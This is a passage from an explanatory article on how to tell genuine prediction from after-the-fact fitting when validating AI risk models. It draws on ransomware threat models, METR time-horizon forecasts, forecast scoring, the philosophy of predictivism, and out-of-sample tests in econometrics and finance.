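# Telling genuine prediction from after-the-fact fit when AI risk models are validated

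## What is being validated, and what a backtest is

AI risk models are structured estimates of the harm that artificial intelligence could cause, or of the abilities that would make such harm possible. Analysts use them to estimate the yearly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks, explore what might follow from a decision, or project how capable AI systems will be in a year. Validating a model means gathering evidence that people can rely on its results, and the most persuasive evidence is usually a match with events. But a match can look exactly the same on a chart whether the modellers understood something about the world before the events took place or fitted the model to results they already knew. Philosophers of science call the second case accommodation.

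The difference matters in practice because governments have begun to ask for this kind of modelling. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to model systemic risks by "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that the Code does not define the phrase, and they find no expert consensus on what it means. AI risk models also lack the kind of outcome record that actuaries can use to check a flood model. Developers therefore have considerable freedom to choose both a method and the evidence that it works. The outputs could have real consequences. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues want to support claims of the form "if an AI system scores above this level on a benchmark, we can be 90% confident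 that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion", which a regulator could compare with a legal threshold.

### Three kinds of model

A threat model breaks a harm into factors and multiplies them. In Murray and colleagues' version, risk is the frequency with which someone sets off a chain of events, times the probability that the chain runs to its end, times the resulting harm. For deliberate misuse, they split the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year.

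Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models. One covers ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, on firms of 75 to 250 employees. Its baseline, which assumes no useful help from AI, has a best guess of 10 criminal groups making 200 attempts each per year. About 10% of attempts succeed technically, about 30% of those victims pay, and the attackers seek an average ransom of about $100,000. So:

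- 10 × 200 = 2,000 attempts
- 2,000 × 0.10 = 200 successful attacks
- 200 × 0.30 = 60 payments
- 60 × $100,000 = $6 million a year in ransoms

This simplification leaves out losses other than ransoms and uses a single best guess for each factor. The full method replaces each guess with a range (1 to 40 groups, 75 to 500 attempts) and draws from the ranges many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if the criminals had an AI system able to solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.

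Murray and colleagues drew on three estimates to set the number of attempts at 200. An estimate of how much work a ten-person gang can handle gave 150. Records of successful attacks, divided by the assumed 10% success rate, gave 350. A guess about how often a gang must get paid to stay motivated gave 400. They chose 200, leaning towards the first estimate. This is reasonable when data are thin, but it makes the model harder to check later. If someone compares the model's count of successful attacks with the same records, any agreement will be due in part to the use of those records in setting the number of attempts.

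A simulator generates chains of events instead of a single total. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with advice from a language model and has a language model list what could follow from it, then what could follow from each of those events, level by level. Each event has a description (such as "Increased public concern about AI job displacement"), a likelihood of low, medium or high, a timescale of days, months or years, and a severity. The search stops at a set depth, or earlier if every new event is unlikely. The chains are used to improve the advice, and on average the improved answers won more than 70% of comparisons with strong rivals on existing safety benchmarks. Those comparisons tested the advice. Testing the chains against history would first require deciding what probability "medium" stands for and what counts as an increase in public concern.

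The third kind is a forecast of a measured capability, such as a benchmark score. Much of the recent argument concerns one measure, the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and times them, falling back on expert estimates for some tasks. Each AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes. The curve, which METR sets out in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), amounts to

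p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success, t the time a human needs, h the 50% time horizon and β the steepness of the decline. Take a system with h = 2 hours and β = 1. Its predicted success rate is 50% on two-hour tasks, 80% on half-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the system can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of similar length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the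 rest.

Horizons have grown quickly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of METR's work, estimates a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and projected that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) contains a more specific forecast, made on 14 January 2026. The median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Continuing the 2019–2025 trend would have given somewhat less than 20 hours.

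### Backtests and out-of-sample tests

A backtest checks a model against events that have already happened. The modellers may have built the model before or after those events, and most of the difficulty in telling prediction from after-the-fact fit arises because the term "backtest" covers both cases.

In finance, the model usually exists before the data used to test it. Each day a bank estimates a loss that it should exceed only rarely, known as value at risk, and later counts the days on which it lost more. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, describes this as a continuing exercise on a model already in use. If a bank expects to exceed its estimate on 1% of days, it should see two or three breaches in 250 trading days, and ten would be alarming. A researcher can also backtest a model by building it this year and running it on last year's events, but this is much weaker evidence.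 Even the bank's method needs plenty of data. According to the Open Risk Manual, backtesting is reliable only for market prices, parts of retail lending and frequent operational losses, a list that does not include catastrophes caused by AI.

An out-of-sample test is stricter because it uses only data that played no part in building, tuning (setting the parameters of) or choosing the model. METR ran one on its own curve, using roughly 230 tasks that fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. For each AI system, the analyst removed one family, fitted the curve to the others, predicted the system's success on the missing family, and repeated this for every family. The best predictions came from a version in which all systems share one value of β. The test is fair for each fitted curve even though it uses no future data. However, the same families can serve as an out-of-sample test only once.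 If METR adopts the shared β because of this result, the held-out families will have helped to choose the model, and METR will need new tasks to test it out of sample.

Splitting the data by date gets closer to forecasting. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, fits a trend to the horizons of leading models released before coding agents took off and compares the trend's predictions with the horizons of later models. It notes that this cannot validate the future path. As in any check of this sort, the later results were also public when the study was written, so they could have influenced the choice of a straight line or the cutoff date, even though none of them entered the fit.

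### Scoring a forecast

Suppose that in January 2025 an analyst gives a 70% probability that police in some country will record at least 900 successful ransomware attacks on small firms during the year. The forecast needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. They must specify which police register to use, which firms count, what "successful" means, and the date when someone reads the total.

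Such a forecast is usually graded by its Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better. If the police record 900 attacks or more, the analyst gets (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If they record fewer, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Squaring the gap rewards analysts for stating the probability they believe. An analyst who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 by saying so, and 0.30 by claiming certainty.

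Is 0.09 good? That depends on how hard the question was, so the analyst needs a naive benchmark, a simple rival such as "no change" or "the trend continues". Say the count has jumped by a similar amount in three of the past ten years, and the rival therefore says 30%. The skill score is one minus the forecast's score divided by the benchmark's:

- if the event happens, 1 − 0.09/0.49 ≈ 0.82
- if it does not, 1 − 0.49/0.09 ≈ −4.4

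Zero means the forecast did no better than the rival forecast, and a negative number means it did worse. Against a rival forecast that is always 50%, and so always scores 0.25, the same two results would be 0.64 and −0.96. An analyst who picks the rival after seeing the results can make a mediocre forecast look respectable.

A score on one question is very little evidence of forecasting skill. With many questions, graders average the Brier scores before taking the ratio, and can also check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Good calibration is not enough on its own, because a forecaster who always gives the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated without telling anyone anything new. Modellers often also use "calibration" to mean fitting parameters to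 data, which doesn't show whether the probabilities are any good.

### Four dates

Anyone who claims that a model predicted an event should be able to give four dates: when the modellers fixed the model, when its data became available, when someone defined the event, and when someone chose the scoring rule. All four should fall before the outcome could be known.

The invented analyst's 70% came from a small threat model in which 50 gangs each make 200 attempts with a 10% success rate, giving 1,000 successful attacks. The police had recorded 700 the year before, and at the end of 2025 the count is 800. The event did not happen, so the Brier score is 0.49, and predicting no change from the previous year would have been more accurate than the model. The forecast failed, but changing any one of the four dates can make it look successful.

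Now suppose the first date moves to early 2026, when the analyst lowers the success rate to 8%. The model then gives 50 × 200 × 0.08 = 800, which matches the 2025 count exactly. Changing a parameter after a miss is proper, since that is how modellers learn, but the revised model is a new one, and its first test is the count for 2026.

The second date, the date of the data, is easier to miss. The analyst leaves the formula alone but reruns it with the latest police register, which lists only 40 gangs because of arrests made in the spring of 2025. The answer is again 800 (40 × 200 × 0.10), but nobody could have had that register in January. Economists call the version of a dataset available on a given date its vintage, and a fair rerun has to use the January vintage.

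If the definition of the event is still open, the analyst can count schools and charities as small firms, which brings the count to 930 and lowers the Brier score from 0.49 to 0.09. If the scoring rule is still open, the analyst can leave the model and the count unchanged and report that the model "got the direction right", since it pointed to a rise and the count rose.

A model can be made to look more valid than it is in three main ways. Hindsight tuning is setting the model's parameters after the outcome is known. Shifting event definitions means changing what counts as the predicted event once people know what happened. Selective scoring is choosing after the fact which predictions to grade, or how to combine the grades, in a way that changes the verdict. All three can happen in good faith, and late data can slip into a rerun unnoticed.

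In a real forecast, some dates can be clear and others harder to establish. The time-horizon forecast of 14 January 2026 has a clear first date and percentiles that anyone can score. Its data need more care because METR corrected a modelling mistake on 3 March, which cut the published horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the trend in today's table differs slightly from the one the forecaster saw. The main difficulty is defining the event. The forecast's median was 24 hours, but since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Resolving the forecast will require longer tasks or a new way of interpreting results from the current ones, and such choices can change the answer substantially. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February, METR calculated a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all its tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes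 on the unpublished ones alone, and considered both approaches reasonable.

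## Whether predicting a result counts for more than fitting it

The date on which someone fixed a model matters only if it affects how far anyone should trust the model. Two people can hold the same model, with the same fit to the same data, when only one of them wrote it down before the data came in. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1840s over whether the model deserves more credit when it was written down first. William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance and must therefore be true. John Stuart Mill thought such successes "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and saw no reason for scientists to make much of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted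 it than when the theorist built the theory to fit it.

Douglas and Magnus (2013) imagine three scientists in *State of the field*. The first predicts a result from her theory, then runs a test that confirms it. The second collects the evidence, then changes her theory to match. The third does the same in secret, then publicly "predicts" the result and gets it again. Most people feel that the third scientist has cheated, but if fit is all that matters, what she lied about has no bearing on her theory.

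### The case that timing is irrelevant

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them by a fixed rule. For a theory H and evidence E, the rule is:

odds on H after E = odds on H before E × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly E supports H. It has no term for when anyone learned E or first thought of H. On this simple view, a ratio of 16 gives H the same support whichever came first.

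Colin Howson used an urn of black and white tickets in unknown proportion to show that data can support a hypothesis built to fit them. If 620 of 1,000 independent draws are black, the draws strongly support the hypothesis that about 62% of the tickets are black, even if someone read that hypothesis straight off the data. The example refutes the null support thesis, which holds that a theory gains no support from evidence its author built it to fit. Ronald Giere had defended the thesis by arguing that such evidence "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Howson replied that a hypothesis has a fixed content, which any given fact either refutes or doesn't. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, adds that the thesis has an awkward consequence. Suppose a theory has predicted a hundred results, and its author modifies it to cover one more while keeping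 the old successes. The null support thesis implies that the improved theory has no support, even though the worse one it replaced has plenty.

John Maynard Keynes called the peculiar virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" and thought that prediction seems impressive because of the reasons behind the hypothesis, not its timing. People who propose a hypothesis before the data arrive usually have some reason for it, whereas people who propose one merely because it fits often have none.

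Howson's version of this uses a free parameter, meaning a number that a theory leaves open. Suppose two rival frameworks each start with a probability of 20%. The first entails E. The second entails E only if its free parameter has a certain value, which has a one-in-ten chance under that framework. The fitted version of the second framework therefore starts at 2%. Since the first framework and this fitted version both entail E, observing E doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities, and the first remains ten times as probable. That gap comes from the starting probabilities, though an onlooker might attribute it to prediction.

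### How the theorist got there

The argument from the formula is incomplete because it treats E as all the evidence, when people often also know something about how the hypothesis came about. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, used a coin example to show how much that knowledge can matter. In one case, a subject watches 99 tosses, reads back the results, and predicts that the 100th will be heads. In the other, the subject writes down all 100 results beforehand, with heads for the 100th, and the first 99 prove correct. The people Maher asked gave heads on the 100th toss a probability of about one half in the first case and nearly one in the second, although the hypothesis and the 99 results are the same in both.

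Someone who is guessing will predict 99 coin tosses correctly with probability (1/2)^99, about 1.6 in 10^30. After 99 correct predictions, even someone who initially gave the subject a one-in-a-trillion chance of having a reliable method should favour that explanation over guessing by more than 10^17 to one. If the subject had only read back results that were already known, that would be no evidence of a method.

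Maher sees the same reasoning in the reception of Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table. The 1871 table covered 62 known elements and left gaps for undiscovered ones, and chemists were sceptical. After gallium and scandium were discovered and filled two of the gaps, the Royal Society gave Mendeleev a medal, before germanium had filled the third. Going from 62 elements to 64 hardly explains such a change of mind, but evidence that Mendeleev's way of finding patterns worked would. Historians still dispute the case, and Douglas and Magnus think it is unclear how much the predictions persuaded chemists and how much the table's neat ordering of known facts did.

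Marc Lange changed one detail of the coin story by making the 99 tosses strictly alternate, starting with tails. Someone who forecasts heads for the 100th toss after merely watching the others is then about as believable as someone who predicted them all. The pattern is obvious, so nobody needs a prediction to show that there is one. Maher's proof has similar limits, since prediction adds nothing if everyone already knows how reliable the method is.

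### Evidence that nobody used

Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos had asked for evidence that was unknown when a theory was proposed. Elie Zahar objected in 1973 that this gave too much weight to when the evidence was discovered. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain, yet this fact counts heavily in favour of Einstein's general relativity. Zahar argued that it counts because Einstein had not used it to build the theory. Philosophers now call evidence "use-novel" if it was not used to build the theory it supports, regardless of when it was discovered.

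John Worrall explained why it should matter whether a result was used to build a theory. A theory usually has a core idea plus some free parameters. The wave theory of light, for instance, doesn't fix the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can shine the lamp through two slits, measure the bright and dark fringes, and calculate the wavelength from them. With that wavelength, the theory fits the fringes, but the fit supports this version of the theory only if there is independent reason to believe that light is a wave. Worrall calls this conditional support. If the same version then correctly predicts the pattern from a single slit, the result also supports the core idea.

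The analyst who lowered a success rate from 10% to 8% to match a count of 800 ransomware attacks is in the same position as the physicist with the fringes. The count is decent evidence for 8% if the rest of the model is right, but it is no evidence that the rest is right.

Votsis, in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, quotes Worrall's argument that fit alone gives no grounds for preferring one core idea to another, since anyone can build any core idea into a system whose consequences match the observations. Astronomers using Ptolemy's system could reproduce the apparent backward motion of the planets by adding circles to circles and adjusting them, whereas in Copernicus's system the backward motion follows from watching other planets from a moving Earth.

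Whether Einstein had Mercury in mind is a biographical question, and biographers disagree about it. Worrall's later position avoids this problem by asking whether a theorist *needed* the evidence to arrive at the theory, which is a question about the theory and its logic. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall argues that Maher, too, found no scientifically significant way in which the order of events matters.

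Peter Lipton worried that a theorist with an awkward result to explain is under pressure to fudge. When chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of phlogiston, the stuff that burning supposedly released, proposed that it had negative weight. Colleagues could see that this fit poorly with everything else they believed, so they did not need to know whether the result came before the explanation. Often, though, a poor fit is harder to see, especially for the person responsible. Lipton argues that a theorist cannot fudge a theory to fit a result that is not yet in, so a successful prediction gives some assurance where direct inspection is unreliable.

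### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, state the worry in statistical terms. Measurements contain noise, so a good theory should not match them perfectly. If a theory fits the data more closely than a good theory would, it has also fitted the noise, which is called overfitting.

Suppose the true relation is y = 2x, and five measurements at x = 1 to 5 are each off by 1, alternately too high and too low. The recorded values are 3, 3, 7, 7 and 11. A fourth-degree polynomial, a curve with five adjustable numbers, can pass exactly through all five points, while the best-fitting straight line misses them all. At x = 6, where the true value is 12, the line gives 12.2 and the polynomial gives 43.

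Hirotugu Akaike found a way to allow for this without waiting for the sixth point. His estimate of how well a type of curve will predict new data is

log P(data, given the best-fitting curve of that type) − k

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the first term is minus half the sum of the squared misses, apart from a constant that is the same for every curve.

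| Type of curve | k | Sum of squared misses | Akaike score | Prediction at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 1 | 44.8 | −23.4 | 6.2 |
| Sloping line | 2 | 4.8 | −4.4 | 12.2 |
| Fourth-degree polynomial | 5 | 0 | −5.0 | 43 |

Higher scores are better, so the sloping line does best, though with five points its lead is narrow. The flat line does worst, which shows that the score does not depend on simplicity alone.

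Hitchcock and Sober apply this to two invented scientists. Penny Predictor proposes a theory after seeing part of the data and then accurately predicts the rest. Annie Accommodator sees all the data before proposing hers. Whether Penny's theory deserves more trust depends on what else is known. If the two theories are the same, or if anyone can calculate and compare their Akaike scores, it makes no difference that Penny predicted some of the data and Annie did not. If outsiders know neither the theories nor the methods behind them, Penny's success is a sign that she did not overfit, and they have no equivalent evidence about Annie. Some accommodation carries no risk of overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober give the example of a woman who measures her desk, reads 150 centimetres off the tape and concludes, with no need to predict the width first, that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres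 wide.

In *Bayes not Bust!*, Dowe, Gardner and Oppy argue that the Akaike score is inadequate for many statistical problems. They prefer a Bayesian measure of simplicity, based on the length of the shortest message that would convey both theory and data. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses a harder puzzle, which is that some machine learning models fit noisy data exactly and still predict new data well. A perfect fit is therefore a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that a model is bad. This makes a test on unused data more valuable, because it doesn't rely on counting parameters.

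### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo considers a test more severe the more likely a hypothesis would be to fail it if the hypothesis were false. Prediction and severity often go together, but Mayo insists that they don't always. A teacher who averages a class's test scores and announces the result has built a hypothesis from the data, and it would have fitted whatever the scores had been. The test is still as severe as a test can be, because a false claim about the average would disagree with the scores.

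Mayo takes the same view of a famous decision to discard data. In 1919 astronomers tested general relativity by measuring how far the Sun bends starlight. Two sets of results supported Einstein, while a third, from Sobral in Brazil, went against him. The astronomers threw out the third, saying that the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. They decided this after seeing the numbers, but in Mayo's view the claim about the mirror had passed a severe test. Robert Hudson has questioned whether the grounds for that claim were so good, but the state of the mirror is the right thing to argue about.

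In 1959, Leslie Kish described a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. It found several high correlations. With so many pairs, some were likely to be highly correlated even if no infant experience had any effect. A researcher who searches for one of these correlations and presents it as a finding has used a test that at least one pair was almost certain to pass.

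### Twenty variants

Suppose a researcher thinks that sea temperatures drive the wheat harvest, and publishes a model based on this idea that closely matches last year's harvest. Building the model meant choosing a stretch of ocean, a set of months and so on, and other choices would have given other variants. Assume that any one variant has an 80% chance of a close match if the idea is right, and a 5% chance, by luck, if it is wrong. A reader initially gives the idea a 20% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 4.

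If the researcher tried only the published variant, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.05 = 16. The odds become 4 to 1, so the reader should be 80% confident.

The published chart is the same, but the reader now learns that the researcher tried twenty variants and published one that matched. If the idea is wrong and the lucky matches are independent, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 0.64. If the idea is right, a match somewhere among the twenty is practically certain. A match is therefore only about 1/0.64, or 1.56, times as likely if the idea is right as if it is wrong, which raises the reader's confidence from 20% to just 28%.

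Readers usually don't know how many variants were tried. A reader who thinks one variant and twenty are equally likely should average the two cases, which gives a ratio of about 0.90/0.35, or 2.6, and a confidence of 39%. Even suspecting a search therefore removes most of the match's value as evidence.

The strength of the support depends on how the variant was chosen, not when. A colleague who picked a single variant months after the harvest figures were published, but without looking at them, would still deserve the full ratio of 16. A researcher who posted twenty different forecasts before the harvest, then drew attention only to one that came true, would deserve 1.56. If all twenty results are published, a reader can work out the support directly, without knowing which variant the researcher tried first. Sixteen matches would strongly support the idea, but a single match would count against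 it, because luck alone would produce one on average. Econometricians have formal corrections for repeated tries, but these also require an honest count of the tries.

Keynes and Howson could accept the whole calculation because it uses the ordinary Bayesian formula and has no term for time. Predictivists could accept it too, because a single forecast made in advance rules out the search that a reader would otherwise have to suspect. The two sides agree on far more than the quarrel between Whewell and Mill suggests. They still disagree about whether prediction would carry extra weight for a reader who knew everything about how the model was built.

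### Strong and weak predictivism

Strong predictivism is the view that predicting a result is better in itself than fitting it, all else being equal. Weak predictivism is the view that prediction is a sign of something else that matters, such as a reliable method, a theory that was not fudged to fit the data, or a curve that does not overfit.

Old evidence such as Mercury's orbit refutes the claim that only new facts can support a theory. Critics often use it against predictivism in general, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that Mercury would have counted for even more if astronomers had discovered the shift in its orbit after 1915. Maher makes the same reply about Galileo's experiments on falling bodies, which supported Newton's later theory. Old evidence is even less of a problem for strong predictivists who define prediction by use, since Mercury's orbit was a prediction on Zahar's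 account. It is also awkward for simple Bayesians, because once evidence E is certain its probability is 1, and their formula then implies that E supports nothing. Howson's remedy is to calculate with the probabilities of someone who has not yet learned E, which works in easy cases and has led to a long technical literature on the hard ones.

The more serious problem for strong predictivism is that nobody has explained why the origin of a theory should matter in itself. Dellsén notes that no existing account of justification gives it a role. Roger White defends the view by comparing a theorist to an archer whose hits are evidence of good aim. He argues that even a scientist with all the available evidence cannot be certain how reliable scientific reasoning and instruments are, and so always learns something more from a successful prediction. This is a good point, but it treats prediction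 as a sign of reliability, much as the weak view does, and adds that the sign never becomes redundant.

Weak predictivism is consistent with the urn, test-score and Mercury examples because it allows that accommodated evidence can be excellent. White calls it uncontroversial, and even Robin Collins, in a paper written against the value of prediction, concedes that knowing a theory predicted its data can tell people something about the theory. But weak predictivism treats prediction only as a sign of some underlying feature, so prediction loses its value wherever people can check that feature for themselves. Douglas and Magnus answer that working scientists can never check everything, and that prediction guards against several faults at once.

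Accommodation can also have an advantage over prediction. Dellsén argues that it offers some protection against fraud, since nobody can have faked data to support a hypothesis that did not yet exist. Dellsén's example is climate science, where modellers tune parameters to existing temperature records. Philosophers disagree about how much support those records give the models tuned to them. Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl deny that predictivism holds in this case, while Mathias Frisch defends a weak form of it. Dellsén thinks the tuning gives a further reason for trust, because even a hostile critic cannot reasonably say that someone doctored the records to suit the model. This is a reason to trust the data, but not the search that produced the model. In the harvest example, nobody had tampered with the figures, but trying twenty variants still cut the likelihood ratio from 16 to 1.56.

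## What econometrics and finance found when models met new data

Economists have been able to test fitted models on new data on a large scale, because exchange rates and share prices provide new figures every month, the records go back decades, and journals have published many models that fit the past well. Since the early 1980s, several groups have tested these models on data not used to fit them. Most of the models did no better than very simple ones, and many did worse.

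### Stepping through the past

Splitting a dataset once, by date, tests a model at only one moment. Researchers get many tests out of the same data by stepping through it:

1. Pick a starting date late enough to leave a reasonable amount of earlier data.
2. Fit the model using only the data up to that date.
3. Forecast the next month and record the error.
4. Move on a month, refit the model and forecast again, until the data run out.

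With an expanding window, each refit uses all the data up to that point. A rolling window keeps a fixed length, say ten years, so the oldest month drops out whenever a new one comes in. An expanding window gives steadier estimates, while a rolling one adapts faster if the relationship is changing. The window length is another setting that a researcher can adjust after seeing the results.

Suppose the model's errors turn out smaller on average than those of a naive benchmark. The lead might be luck, and Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard check for this in 1995. For each forecast, take the difference

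d = (benchmark's error)² − (model's error)²

and then calculate

DM = average of d / standard error of that average

For forecasts one step ahead, the standard error is roughly s/√T, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and T is the number of forecasts. If the two methods are equally accurate, DM will fall outside the range −1.96 to 1.96 about one time in twenty. If the average difference is 1.5 and s is 6, then with 36 monthly forecasts DM is 1.5/(6/√36) = 1.5, which could easily be due to chance. With 144 forecasts and the same average difference and s, DM is 3.0, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

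The simple version breaks down in two common situations. First, twelve-month forecasts made every month overlap, so one shock affects many of them and the standard error has to be larger. Second, when the benchmark is a special case of the model, as "no change" often is, the model estimates extra coefficients that would be zero if the benchmark were right, and the noise in those estimates adds error to its forecasts. Later tests correct for this added error, some with a formula and others by simulating thousands of histories in which the predictor has no effect.

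### Exchange rates and the random walk

By the late 1970s economists had several models that explained exchange rates from money supplies, national incomes, interest rates, inflation and trade balances, and these fitted the data reasonably well. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested three of these models on the dollar's rate against the pound, the mark, the yen and a weighted group of currencies. Their data began in March 1973, when the major currencies started to float. They fitted each model to the data up to November 1976 and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead, then added December's data, refitted and forecast again, continuing to June 1981. They called these "rolling regressions", although they kept the earlier months in the sample as they added new ones. The main benchmark was a random walk, which forecasts that the future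 rate will equal today's.

A model of this kind needs future values of its inputs to forecast. If it fails, its defenders can say that the theory was sound but nobody could have foreseen the money supply. Meese and Rogoff removed this excuse by giving the models the true later values of every input, and the models still lost. The figures below are typical errors, in percent, for the dollar–mark rate, from versions of the models that use price levels instead of monetary variables.

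| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 3.17 | 8.71 | 12.98 |
| Flexible prices | 3.31 | 9.78 | 15.25 |
| Sticky prices | 3.78 | 11.28 | 16.89 |
| Sticky prices and trade balances | 3.68 | 10.51 | 17.52 |

The random walk itself forecast poorly, with a typical error of 18.3% for the yen at twelve months. Meese and Rogoff claimed only that the models did not forecast significantly better than it did, even with information that no real forecaster could have had.

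They also reported how many alternatives they had tried, varying the measure of money, the stand-in for expected inflation and the method of estimation. A few combinations beat the random walk. With one measure of inflation, the model with trade balances did so by 2 percentage points on the weighted dollar at twelve months. Averages of two forecasts sometimes beat it as well, but no pairing did so for more than one exchange rate. A researcher who had published only one of these successes would have reported a real out-of-sample result that gave little evidence that the model could forecast exchange rates.

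Since the models had the true inputs, something else must have caused their failure. Rogoff (2008), in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*, points to relationships that shifted over time or equations that were wrong from the start. Rogoff was surprised that the result had held up for 25 years, because the original study had less than a decade of data. By then there were some exceptions, as models did better at horizons beyond two years and the currencies of commodity exporters such as Australia tracked world commodity prices. Rogoff was willing to call the glass "10 percent full" for major currencies at horizons of a month to a year.

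### Predicting the stock market

The equity premium is the return on shares minus the interest on short-term government debt. Economists have proposed dozens of variables that might predict it, from dividends to inflation. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, put the best-known ones through the same expanding-window test, with data going back as far as 1872 for some of them. The naive benchmark was the average premium up to the date of each forecast, and the score was

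out-of-sample R² = 1 − (model's mean squared error / benchmark's mean squared error)

This is a skill score, where zero means a tie. Twelve of the single-variable models were not statistically significant even when fitted to the full period. Five models were significant, and their scores for annual forecasts, in percent, were as follows.

| Predictor | Fitted to all the data | Out of sample |
|---|---|---|
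| Book value relative to market value | 3.20 | −1.72 |
| Investment relative to capital | 6.63 | −1.77 |
| Net issue of shares | 8.15 | −5.07 |
| Shares as a proportion of all new financing | 9.15 | 2.04 |
| All the predictors together | 13.81 | −139.03 |

The scores include a downward adjustment that grows with the number of variables. The adjustment is small for the first four rows, so a score just below zero there means the model forecast about as well as the historical average. The adjustment accounts for part of the large negative score in the last row, but that model still had by far the worst forecasts, even though it had the best fit. Its typical error was about six percentage points a year larger than that of the historical average. The one positive score depended on the starting date and fell to −1.00 when the forecasts began in 1965.

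Welch and Goyal found a worse problem with a predictor called cay, which compares consumption with wealth and income. Its inventors had estimated the coefficients used to calculate it from the whole dataset. Calculated this way, cay scored 16.78% out of sample, far above anything in the table. When Welch and Goyal re-estimated the coefficients at each date using only the data available by then, the score dropped to −4.33%. The forecasting regression had correctly used only observations up to each date, but the original cay values depended on later data, which someone checking only the regression would have missed.

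Goyal, Welch and Zafirov's later update, *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2024), added 29 variables from 26 papers published after the first study and extended the data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant even in sample, and half of the rest did poorly out of sample, though a small number held up. An earlier version with data to 2020, Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, reports an out-of-sample score of 16.68% for a measure based on company accruals (the gap between reported profits and cash). A poor score isn't always final either, since investment relative to capital, a near-tie in the original annual test, scored a significant 2.26% in quarterly data.

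### What happened after publication

Studies that claim to predict which shares will outperform others provide a larger sample of claims. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff collected 97 predictors from 80 studies. For each predictor, they formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the lowest. They compared each portfolio's returns during the original study's data period, between the end of that period and publication, and after publication.

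The average monthly return was 0.582% in the first period, 0.402% in the second and 0.264% in the third. Those averages mix predictors with different histories, so McLean and Pontiff used a regression that compares each predictor with itself across periods. They estimated that returns were 0.150 percentage points lower in the second period than in the first, and 0.337 points lower in the third. Those falls are 26% and 58% of the original return.

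Few investors knew of a predictor before publication, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% fall in that period as an upper limit on the part of the original result that was a statistical artefact. They attribute the further 32-point fall after publication to investors who read the papers and traded on them until part of the profit was gone. On that reading, much of the later decline happened because the finding was real. Forecasts of harm can have the same problem. A ransomware forecast may look wrong because firms believed it and improved their backups.

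### How a held-out sample wears out

A researcher whose model fails on held-out data can change the model and try again. After enough attempts, some version will pass, and the researcher can truthfully report fitting it on one set of data and testing it on another. Suppose a worthless model has a 5% chance of passing the in-sample test and an independent 5% chance of passing the held-out test. Its chance of passing both is 1 in 400, so a computer that tries 400 worthless models will find, on average, one that passes both.

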